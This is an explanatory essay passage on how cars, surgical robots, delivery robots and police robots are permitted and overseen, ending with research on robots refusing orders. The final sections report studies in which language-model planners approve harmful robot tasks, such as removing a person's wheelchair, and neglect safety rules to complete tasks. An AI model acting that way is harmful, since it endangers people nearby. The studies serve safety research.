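| Testing with a safety driver | Test on public roads with a person ready to take over | Proof that it can pay for damage |
| Driverless testing | Test with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | Offer the cars or rides in them commercially | Another 50,000 test miles without a driver, a safety case, and records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars |

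The CPUC's permits follow a similar order. A company first carries passengers for free in a pilot and may later apply to charge fares. Each step has separate permits for service with and without a safety driver. In February 2022, Waymo and Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, received the first permits to charge fares, with a safety driver on board, according to CPUC (2022).

The mileage requirements provide weak statistical evidence of safety. Even if a car covered all 100,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three would show only that it crashes no more than about 16 times as often as human drivers. For deaths, the limit is about 2,750 times the human rate. The miles can expose cars that are plainly unfit to drive, but the DMV has to rely mostly on the safety case. It may ask outside experts to review the case, and must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". Covington's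 *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the rules don't define that phrase. This gives officials a lot of discretion, though a fixed number would tempt companies to collect easy miles until they reached it.

The California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require a company to state its cars' operational design domain and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. The company must list conditions its cars can't handle reliably, which might include construction zones. It needs new approval to add an area, a type of road or different hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. That approval requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles throughout the intended domain.

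The DMV can also take back part of a permission by cutting the number of cars, closing certain roads or areas, shortening the hours, or putting a safety driver back in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but may act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company gets a restriction lifted by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. In an emergency, local officials can order the cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

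### How Cruise lost its permits in 2023

Cruise's history shows how quickly a company can lose its place at the last stage. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within about a week, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but also hit her. It then tried to pull over, as a car should after a minor bump, and dragged her about six metres underneath. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited an unreasonable risk to the public and said the company had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. General Motors stopped funding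 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Most of the evidence in a system of staged permits comes from the company that wants the permit. A regulator can accept some uncertainty about a car's failure rate, but if it can't trust the company's account of a crash, the company's record of miles without incident is much weaker evidence too.

### Waymo's safety figures and its two recurring faults

Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, according to Dnistran in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that a year earlier the company claimed 91 per cent fewer of these crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo based the earlier figures on about 127 million driverless miles. At the rate in the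 RAND report, human drivers would have had only one or two deaths over that distance, too few for a comparison, so serious injuries are the better measure for now.

The company made these comparisons itself, but some outside evidence is consistent with them. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars.

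A fleet of cars can have a good average safety record and still have a serious fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. The cars had detected the buses and had stopped or begun to stop. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software then classified the car as possibly blocking the bus and moved it off to let the bus through. That would be appropriate with an ordinary bus, but children may be crossing in front of a stopped school bus. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, so the miles Waymo's cars had driven before then were poor evidence about the fault.

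Waymo reported no collisions from this and updated the software in November 2025. But the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations and said at least five came after the supposed fix. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, is asking whether the fix failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

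The other fault appeared on freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of the company's engineering directors said at the time that construction and police activity can be different there. Waymo withdrew from freeways in May 2026 because its cars had been entering closed construction zones, at least 13 times according to the June recall. It returned in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police cars slowing traffic.

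On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company then stopped freeway rides in every state. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban followed both incidents, though the DMV's stated reason was that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

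The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, and the rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much driving that might take. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars used to enter a closed zone once in every million freeway miles. Waymo would then need to drive about 3 million miles without an entry to show that the new software had helped at all, and 30 million to show that it had cut the rate tenfold. It can reduce that mileage by testing near closed lanes, where a hundred passes provide more evidence than a million miles of open road. Waymo is still testing on freeways outside California with a person behind the wheel.

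The ban does not affect Waymo's service on city streets. The CPUC's undated table *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo as the only company with an active permit for driverless deployment. Amazon's Zoox has a driverless pilot permit, and Cruise's permits still appear as suspended.

### Is beating the average driver enough?

The usual test for a robotaxi is whether it crashes less often than human drivers. A good argument for this test is that, if Waymo's figures are even roughly right, moving miles from human drivers to robotaxis prevents injuries, and people will be hurt while a regulator waits for perfect cars. Kalra and Paddock also count such a delay as a serious error, though they suggest it may worry people less than allowing a dangerous car on the road.

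But the average driver is a low standard. Alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of the fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite. A robotaxi could therefore be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than the sober, attentive taxi driver it replaces.

An average also doesn't show who is at risk. A fleet could injure far fewer passengers and pedestrians in cities but put road workers at greater risk than before, and the total would still look excellent. The workers could reasonably complain that other people's safety doesn't make up for a car driving into their construction zone. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, accepts that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but says they often can't understand context. Even drivers who never crash aren't allowed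 to pass a stopped school bus, and there seems to be little reason to let a company's cars do it.

Shared software makes such faults worse. If one motorist misunderstands the law on school buses, only that motorist has to relearn it, but an error in Waymo's software could make thousands of cars pass school buses illegally on the same morning. But one good update can correct all of those cars, which is impossible with human drivers. The two recalls show that a company can announce a correction before it works.

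Beating the average driver is a strong reason to allow robotaxis somewhere, but it is little help in deciding which roads to allow them on. For that decision, a regulator needs results broken down by type of road and by who was at risk. California took roughly this approach in November, when it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on streets.

### Robotic surgery and the purpose of an operation

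A robotaxi passenger knows at the end of the ride whether the car has done its job. Cancer surgery is meant to stop the cancer from coming back, so even when an operation goes perfectly, it can take years to find out whether it worked.

Surgeons control today's standard surgical robots. The surgeon usually sits at a console, watches a magnified image from inside the patient and moves two hand controls, and the robot's arms copy those movements with small instruments. Because the robot doesn't decide where to cut, the evidence on these operations is about a tool and a technique, and can't show how well AI would operate by itself.

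By the 2010s many surgeons treated early cervical cancer by removing the womb and surrounding tissue through small cuts, with or without a robot. Patients lost less blood and went home sooner than after open surgery, and studies of past patients had found similar survival. Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues expected to show that the newer method was no worse in *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (2018), usually called the LACC trial. At 33 hospitals around the world, they randomly assigned 319 women to surgery through small cuts and 312 to open surgery.

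The trial's safety committee halted recruitment early because more of the women assigned to surgery through small cuts were relapsing and dying than of those assigned to open surgery. After four and a half years, 86.0 per cent of the small-cut group were alive and free of the disease, compared with 96.5 per cent of the open-surgery group. At three years, 93.8 per cent of the small-cut group were alive, compared with 99.0 per cent of the open-surgery group. A final analysis in 2024 confirmed the gap, with 90.6 per cent and 96.2 per cent alive at four and a half years. Nobody is sure of the cause, but surgeons suspect the instrument that holds the womb in position, the gas that inflates the abdomen, or tumour cells that spill when they cut the specimen free.

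Only 15.6 per cent of the operations through small cuts in LACC were robot-assisted. That is about 45 women, too few to judge the robot separately. An American study by Melamed and colleagues (2018) provides some of the missing evidence. It compared the records of 2,461 women, and about 80 per cent of those who had surgery through small cuts had it with a robot. Within four years, 9.1 per cent of the women who had surgery through small cuts had died, compared with 5.3 per cent after open surgery. The women were not assigned to either type of surgery at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the difference in deaths. The Swedish-led RACC trial was set up to compare robot-assisted and open surgery directly.

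In February 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned patients and surgeons about using robotic devices for mastectomy and for treating or preventing cancer, because nobody had established that they were safe and effective for those purposes. The FDA clears surgical robots for particular operations, and it had cleared some for removing the womb. But it had generally judged them on complications within about 30 days, which was too short a time to reveal what LACC found. Surgeons may legally use a cleared device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, so in practice it was up to them and their hospitals to ask whether women with cancer lived as long after robotic surgery as after open surgery.

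The answer can differ from one operation to the next. In the REAL trial, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned patients with rectal cancer at 11 Chinese hospitals to keyhole surgery with or without a robot. Their results, published in 2025, showed that the cancer had come back in or near the same place within three years in 1.6 per cent of the robot-assisted group and 4.0 per cent of the other group. The robot may have helped because the pelvis is narrow and robotic instruments bend more freely. The trial didn't include open surgery, so it doesn't contradict LACC, but poor results for one cancer aren't a good reason to reject surgical robots for all of them.

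The care home's manager could make the FDA's mistake on a smaller scale if she judged the tray robot only by how many trays it drops. She wanted residents to eat better, and she would learn more about whether they do by weighing them for a few months than by observing another thousand faultless trips.

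## Who should decide when a robot affects people who did not choose it?

The care home's residents have a committee that can ask the manager to remove the tray robot. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot on the sidewalk has nobody so obvious to ask. Even a long record of safe deliveries would be evidence that the robot works, but not that she had agreed to share the sidewalk with it.

No company could ask every passer-by on a street for permission, and if any one of them could veto what is allowed there, no street would have buses or café tables. Consent in public places therefore has to be collective, and some people will have to put up with a robot they argued against. So it matters whom the decision-makers listen to and whether they can make a company obey them.

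### Chicago's delivery robots

In 2022 Mayor Lori Lightfoot brought Chicago's City Council a pilot programme for "personal delivery devices", wheeled robots that carry food orders along the sidewalk. The city licensed Coco Robotics in November 2024, and Serve Robotics launched its service in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The city's transportation department says it is assessing whether the robots can "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the Council extends it.

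Josh Robertson, a resident, started a petition after a robot with bright headlights came towards him and his family on a walk and they got out of its way. He wants the city to pause the pilot until it has evaluated the robots and set clear rules. The petition grew from just over 800 signatures in autumn 2025 to more than 4,600 a year later, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*.

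Early in 2026 the companies wanted to expand to all of the 1st Ward, one of the 50 districts that each elect an alderman to the Council. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, asked residents for their views before deciding on the expansion. More than 750 people replied, and nearly 84 per cent strongly disagreed with sharing the sidewalks with the robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*. Coco then said it would stay within its existing area.

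In late March a Serve robot drove through a bus shelter in West Town and scattered glass across the sidewalk. Within days, a Coco robot hit a shelter in Old Town. IBTimes Singapore reports that both companies paid for the repairs and described such accidents as occasional. On 31 August a runner filmed a group of Coco robots crowding a sidewalk, shown in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco apologised and said several robots had rerouted at once as they left their station. It said it had cleared them within minutes and changed the routing to prevent a repeat, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026).

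In autumn 2026 Serve expanded its robot deliveries to the 6th Ward on the South Side, with 35 restaurants and more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. Serve now delivers for more than 670 restaurants in 15 wards and plans to enter five more neighbourhoods next year. As of October, the Council had not decided what happens to the service after May 2027, though hundreds of restaurants already use it.

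### The case for the robots and the people who have to move

The companies argue that their robots reliably detect and avoid obstacles, and that they reduce traffic and emissions. There is a real benefit when a robot replaces a car, because a car carrying one dinner is far heavier and faster than a robot, but a robot that replaces a bicycle courier doesn't eliminate a car trip. The city's test therefore depends on how the orders were delivered before the robots, which someone could find out from the delivery apps' records.

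Their claim that accidents are rare is also hard to check. Two broken bus shelters would be a good record for a million deliveries but a poor one for ten thousand. IBTimes Singapore reports that Chicago has not published figures for complaints, near misses or collisions since the pilot began, so residents can't see most of the evidence the pilot is supposed to produce.

Some residents like the robots. Carlotta Trevino, who lives in Lakeview East, told CBS News that the robots stop for people and cross with the light, though she worried about somebody losing a job. On the South Side, restaurant owner RL Brown objected to the idea that his area doesn't need what the North Side has. A ban would take the service away from both him and the people who complain about it.

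Disabled pedestrians probably have the most to lose. Most people can step around a robot, and Robertson says they often step into the street to do it, but someone in a wheelchair can't step off a kerb. If a robot 60 centimetres wide stops on a sidewalk 1.5 metres wide, it leaves 90 centimetres, which is just enough for most wheelchairs unless a lamp post narrows the gap. A blind person with a cane may find the robot only by hitting it.

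A robot can endanger a wheelchair user without hitting anyone. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a graduate student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed at the end of a crossing, leaving her stuck in the road as the lights changed. A count of collisions would not include her case, or that of a person who turns back after finding a cluster of robots ahead.

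The robots can help disabled people too. Coco says it sends live information about sidewalk hazards to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, according to La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*. Home delivery also helps people who find it hard to go out. But for them, a sidewalk robot may be worse than the courier it replaced, because a courier can climb the stairs, while a robot's customer has to go to the machine and enter a code.

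Customers and restaurants, like pedestrians, may have to accept a delivery app's decision to use a robot. On 9 October, two Chicago men filed separate lawsuits against Coco and Serve, and both say that a delivery app assigned their orders to a robot they had not selected. Staff at one restaurant told CBS News that they have no say either, because the delivery service picks the driver or the robot.

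The men accuse the companies of breaking an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects measurements of someone's face or hands. Both companies deny collecting any such data. If a court found that the robots' sensors captured it from passers-by, the companies would have to change what the robots record, since they couldn't get a signature from everyone on the street. The law lets people refuse to have their biometric data collected, but they have no similar right over the space the robot takes up.

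### What the ward survey shows

La Spata put out an open call for responses to his survey, and people who are angry about something are more likely to reply than people who don't mind it. The 84 per cent who strongly objected were about 630 people, or a little over 1 per cent of the ward's roughly 55,000 residents.

Strong objectors sent 84 per cent of the replies. If they were as likely to reply as other residents, 84 per cent of the ward would strongly object. If they were ten times as likely to reply, the ratio of strong objectors to everyone else would be 84 to 16 among the replies but only 8.4 to 16 in the ward. By this rough calculation, about 34 per cent of residents would strongly object. The survey results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

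The share who objected rose to 91 per cent when La Spata included replies from outside the ward, so more than 91 per cent of the outsiders must have objected, perhaps because opponents had passed the form around. CBS News reported in its headline that most residents of Lakeview East were opposed, but that neighbourhood lies outside the ward La Spata surveyed.

The survey is still useful because it shows that several hundred people object strongly enough to say so, and La Spata had promised only to listen before approving an expansion. To estimate what the ward thinks, he could have asked 400 randomly chosen residents the same question. If most of them answered, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

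Even in a better sample, other residents could easily outvote wheelchair users, just as the rest of the country could outvote people in care homes. A council therefore needs to consult wheelchair users separately, preferably by paying some of them to try the routes before the robots arrive.

### Toronto, San Francisco and Glendale

Other cities have been stricter. Toronto has barred robots from its sidewalks since 2021, after the city's accessibility committee warned that they would obstruct disabled people. San Francisco restricts them to less busy areas. Its 2017 rules allowed three robots per company and nine citywide, which officials could monitor but which was too few for a delivery business.

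Robots arrived in Glendale, California, before the city council had made any decision about them. Councillors told MyJoyOnline that at first they didn't know which company was running them. One councillor, Ardy Kassakhian, said he had seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. In mid-2026 the council was considering a temporary ban while it worked out rules on insurance, accessibility and busy areas.

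Toronto's approach protects pedestrians best, because a company has to persuade the city before deploying robots, but it also means the city learns nothing about how they work on its own streets. Chicago's pilot could have been a good compromise, since it allows robots for a limited time and a stated purpose, but that depends on the city collecting and publishing the results. Glendale had neither Toronto's protection nor an agreed test like Chicago's.

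### The week San Francisco allowed police robots to kill

San Francisco faced a harder decision about robots in late 2022. A California law passed the year before requires police departments to get approval from their elected local government for certain military-style equipment, including remote-controlled ground vehicles. The San Francisco police therefore had to submit a policy for their robots, which they used mainly to handle bombs and inspect dangerous places.

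Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, had added to the draft a sentence that banned the use of robots for force against any person. The police crossed it out. Their replacement allowed a robot to be "a deadly force option" if someone's life was in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other force available. The department said it had no plans to fit robots with guns, but it wanted to be able to send a robot carrying an explosive charge towards a violent suspect.

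On 29 November the board approved the policy by eight votes to three, after adding requirements that officers first try other tactics or conclude that these would fail, and that only a few senior officers could authorise the robot's use. Protests and national news coverage followed. Local laws in San Francisco need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. At the second vote, on 6 December, the board banned deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

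American police had already killed someone this way. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Micah Johnson, shot dead five police officers, then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, officers attached about half a kilogram of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set it off. It was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill. Dallas had held no public debate about whether its police could do this.

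People made the decisions for all of these robots. In Dallas, an officer steered the robot and officers chose when to detonate the charge, and the San Francisco policy would have worked the same way. The dispute was about whether police should be allowed to kill from a distance, so advances in AI couldn't have settled it, and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets wouldn't have applied.

### Is it better to kill from a distance?

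The main argument for the policy was that officers shouldn't have to die to stop a mass murderer. Johnson had killed five officers, and storming the building would probably have put more at risk. Supporters saw the robot as a last resort for such rare cases. They could also argue that an operator who is not in danger has less reason to panic and more time to be sure of the target.

That last point can also count against the policy. Police may generally use deadly force only when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. If a robot goes in instead of an officer, the officer is no longer in danger, so only danger to somebody else can justify deadly force. Supporters say police may count the danger officers would have faced if they had gone in themselves, because somebody has to end the siege. Opponents answer that police can surround a cornered man and wait.

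A bomb-disposal robot is slow, and officers have to bring it to the scene and prepare it, so it is of little use against someone who is shooting his way through a crowd. It is much better suited to a siege in which nobody is moving, which is also when negotiators have the most time. This strengthens the case for waiting. But if the gunman has hostages or has planted bombs, people could die while the police wait, and Johnson told negotiators that he had planted bombs.

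Critics also feared that a tool approved for the worst cases would spread to ordinary ones, because it makes force easier for the people who use it. They pointed out that a camera gives a poor view of a room and an explosion can't be aimed like a rifle. Better cameras and smaller charges might address some of these objections. Improving the robot would not address the objection of Gordon Mar, a supervisor who had voted for the policy. Before the second vote, he announced that he regretted his earlier vote and said he didn't think making state violence more remote and less human was progress.

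An unarmed robot may be the better way to protect officers. In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent Roscoe, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, into a house in Barnstable where a man had barricaded himself. He shot the robot, and police later arrested him alive. One case doesn't prove much, but it shows that the need to keep officers out of a room does not by itself justify sending in explosives.

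### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, weeks before the San Francisco vote, six robot makers published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible.

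Besides a moral reason, the companies gave a commercial one, which was that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. People are unlikely to welcome a robot at home or at work if they have seen the same model carrying a rifle.

The letter did not affect the San Francisco policy. The companies wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, and police bomb robots are an old technology. The pledge covers newer machines that walk and climb, including some humanoids.

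It also binds only the companies that signed. Ghost Robotics, an American competitor, did not sign, and a year earlier it had shown a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back. Signatories also can't fully control what buyers do. In 2023 American marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot that looked like a Unitree Go1, which anyone could buy online. In 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed robot dogs with rifles during an exercise in Cambodia, and observers again thought they recognised Unitree's models. Unitree has said that it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. That could be true even if the robots were Unitree's, since a small commercial robot may be resold several times.

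A maker can refuse a sale, ban weapons in its terms and stop servicing a robot whose owner breaks them. That may deter a police department that needs spare parts, but it won't stop an army with its own engineers. Boston Dynamics seems to have recognised this limit, because it supported a 2023 Massachusetts bill that would make it illegal to build, sell or use armed robots, with exceptions for the military and for bomb disposal.

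### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon uses sensors to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has asked states to ban such weapons if they target people or if users can't predict their effects well enough. It wants limits on what other autonomous weapons can target and on where and how long they can be used, with a person able to supervise them and switch them off. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, objects on principle to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, which she says in WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026) is "not something that you can fix with better technology". At a five-yearly review conference in Geneva in November 2026,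 the states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). ICRC (2026) regretted that they had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty.

### Votes, permits, consultations and pledges

These cases involve very different robots, but they can be compared by whom each way of deciding hears and what it can enforce.

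| Way of deciding | Example | Whom it hears | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Police robots in San Francisco | Voters' representatives, and people who lobby or protest | A binding rule, until another vote changes it |
| Permit with an end date | Chicago's sidewalk pilot | Mainly companies and officials, unless the city invites others | Conditions on the licence, and removal when it ends |
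| Local consultation | The 1st Ward survey | People who choose to answer | Nothing, unless an official acts on the answers |
| Company pledge | The 2022 open letter | The companies themselves | Terms of sale, against the company's own customers |
| Treaty by consensus | The talks in Geneva | Every member state, each with a veto | Rules for states that join, if they ever agree on any |

A public vote has the clearest authority, and the San Francisco case shows that it can also let people object before police use a robot to kill. State law required the police to write down what they planned to do, so opponents could read the sentence about deadly force and argue against it. The rule requiring two votes then gave opponents a week to change minds. In Dallas, people did not learn that police could kill with a robot until the police had done it.

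Votes can also go wrong. A supporter of the San Francisco policy could say that the supervisors gave in to bad publicity and banned a tool that might one day save lives. But when a robot could kill someone and the need for it is rare, it makes sense to require the police to persuade the board first, because the board could always reconsider a ban, while a death can't be undone.

A close vote may also leave the question unsettled. In October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council voted seven to six to require a person in every robotaxi. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, calling it a backdoor ban, and the council didn't have the nine votes it needed to override him, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*.

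Letting local people decide has a different weakness, because the people who would gain from a robot often don't know who they are. If delivery robots replace enough cars, some pedestrian in Chicago won't be run over next year, but that person won't know to speak at a ward meeting, whereas annoyed neighbours can. A council that hears only complaints will probably refuse too much, just as one that hears only from companies will approve too much. This is another reason to want the figures on car trips, since they are the only way to take the spared pedestrian into account.

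There is little harm in letting each ward decide whether deliveries are worth the clutter. Wicker Park may not want the robots, and Chatham may. But a wheelchair user who crosses a ward boundary still needs a clear kerb ramp on the other side. The city should therefore set minimum standards on width, ramps and stopped robots that apply in every ward and that no local majority can overturn.

The Geneva talks went to the other extreme by letting any one of the convention's 128 countries block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the last morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" in the text after Russia objected, and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

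A veto protects a country from rules it hasn't accepted, in keeping with most international law. But it protects only the states taking part in the negotiations. The civilians whom an autonomous weapon might mistake for soldiers have no vote, though they most clearly never chose the weapon. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without Russia or the United States, as Løvold suggests. It would bind only the countries that joined, so those most eager to build the weapons could ignore it, but it might still make the weapons harder to defend in public.

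Pledges are the weakest of these arrangements, but they are quick. Six companies could agree on a letter without waiting for a legislature, and a refusal to sell takes effect at once. Pledges are most useful before a law exists, or for details a law would miss. But a company can withdraw a pledge as quickly as it made it, and the people at risk then have no way to complain.

Chicago's permit has an advantage over all of these because it expires. If the Council does nothing, the robots have to leave the sidewalks in May 2027, so the companies have to make their case again. To judge that case, the Council would need counts of deliveries, collisions and blocked ramps, an estimate of the car trips saved, a survey of randomly chosen residents, and a report from disabled people who had tried the routes. If the companies refuse to provide their part of this information, the Council has a good reason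 to let the pilot end.

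## Can a robot recognise that an instruction is inappropriate?

A city council can decide which streets a robot may use, and a care home's manager can list the jobs it may do, but neither is usually there when somebody gives the robot an order. The robot at Haidilao in Cupertino would not have spilled sauce if it had seen the laid table and declined to dance beside it. To do that, it would need some way to distinguish an order it can't carry out from one it shouldn't.

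### Five checks on one order

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. Suppose the care home's tray robot is carrying a resident's lunch when a visitor points to a cup of hot tea and tells the robot to take it to her mother.

| Condition | Question | Answer for the cup of tea |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how? | Yes, it carries things to the dining room every day |
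| Capacity | Is it physically able? | Yes, a cup weighs less than a tray |
| Priority and timing | Can it do it now? | Not with its arms full of somebody's lunch |
| Social role | Does its role oblige it to do this for this person? | Probably not, because she is a visitor |
| Permissibility | Would it break a norm? | Yes, the home doesn't let the robot carry hot liquids |

A robot may refuse an instruction because it lacks the training or strength to carry it out, in which case it means "I cannot", or because of who is speaking or what the home allows, in which case it means "I should not". Refusals about timing fall somewhere in between. For example, a robot bringing someone lunch could put it down and fetch another person's tea, so if it says "I can't do it now", it means that delivering the lunch takes priority.

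Briggs and Scheutz built some of these checks into the software of a Nao, a small humanoid. Their central rule is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the result the speaker wants, such as the robot being a metre further forward. The robot adopts φ as its goal if its role obliges it to achieve φ and it has no permission to leave φ undone. Another rule gives it that permission whenever φ might harm anyone, including the robot itself.

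In the demonstration, the Nao stood at the edge of a raised surface and a person told it to walk forward. It accepted the goal and started the routine, but its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it said that it could not do that because there was no support. When the person repeated the order, the safety rule blocked it before the routine began, and the robot answered that walking forward was unsafe. Its legs worked both times, so the first refusal was also about safety, although the robot described it as an inability and the software detected the danger only after the routine had started.

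The person then promised to catch the robot, and it walked. The promise counted as an exception to the safety rule, although the paper describes no check on whether the person could keep it. The researchers wrote the rule about edges by hand and would have needed another for hot tea. They presented the work as a proof of concept. It shows that a robot can refuse for a reason other than inability, if somebody has foreseen that reason.

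### The reason a robot gives for refusing

In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that robots must be able to reject orders that could harm people. How robots phrase the rejection also matters. For example, a man might order a robot to bring him a colleague's backpack so that he can break into the laptop inside. If the robot answers only that its arms are too weak, he may conclude that a stronger robot would have helped him.

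*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) tested which reasons for refusal people prefer when an order is both wrong and difficult. Ninety-seven Americans watched videos in which a Nao robot stood between two people, one of them asleep. The other told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which made nine possible orders. Each participant saw three of these orders and, after each one, watched four refusals and chose a favourite.

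Of the 291 choices, 132 were for the refusal that said only that the act was wrong, and 126 were for the one that added that the robot would probably fail. Another 20 were for a bare "I cannot do that", and 13 were for the refusal that mentioned only the robot's ability. People therefore wanted a moral reason 89 per cent of the time, but were almost evenly split on whether to add the practical one. Some thought the practical reason would teach the speaker what the robot can do, while others thought it weakened the moral point, because whether a robot should throw coffee at someone doesn't depend on how well it can aim.

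The researchers recommend always giving the moral reason and adding the practical one selectively. But participants' choices hardly changed with how difficult or how wrong the order was, so a designer can't use the results to decide when to add it. Participants also knew beforehand what the robot could do, which made the practical reason less useful to them. They rated even the empty-cup order as fairly wrong, at 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 7. They also had plenty of time, whereas a carer in the middle of lunch might want a shorter answer.

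All the refusals in the videos began with "I cannot", even those that gave only a moral reason. The experiment therefore compared explanations and did not test whether people would understand a robot better if it said "I should not".

### How a language model turns a request into movement

Newer robots can take almost any request in ordinary words, so nobody can write a rule in advance for every hazard. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work between models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planner, which watches live video, talks to people and breaks a request into steps. The planner sends each step to a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot's joints.

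For the cup of tea, the planner would receive the visitor's words, the camera video and a list of commands it may use. It would tell the second model, which moves the arms, to pick up the cup, check the video to confirm whether the robot was holding it, and then send the robot to the dining room. The planner can refuse the whole request at the start as inappropriate, or stop before any single step if somebody is in the way. Another model can also check each command before the robot carries it out. The model that moves the arms is less able to judge whether a request is appropriate, because it can't tell from "pick up the cup" who the tea is for.

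*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier version, describes such judgements as one of several layers, above simpler systems that avoid collisions. This upper layer handles semantic safety, which means avoiding actions that are harmful in a particular context. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give the examples of putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Limiting the robot's force would not prevent either action, because a robot can do both gently.

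Planners may also neglect risk to finish the job. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) summarises work by Khan and colleagues on robots that rely on a single language model. The model can hold only a limited amount of text, so the record of a long task leaves less room for the safety rules, and the model tends to favour completing the task.

### What earlier language models agreed to

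In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) gave language models written descriptions of robot tasks and asked whether each was acceptable and feasible. Models approved of taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Some also accepted waving a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers, or photographing someone in a shower without consent. In other tests, a model labelled people untrustworthy if the prompt described them as "gypsy" or "mute", but not if it described them as European or able-bodied.

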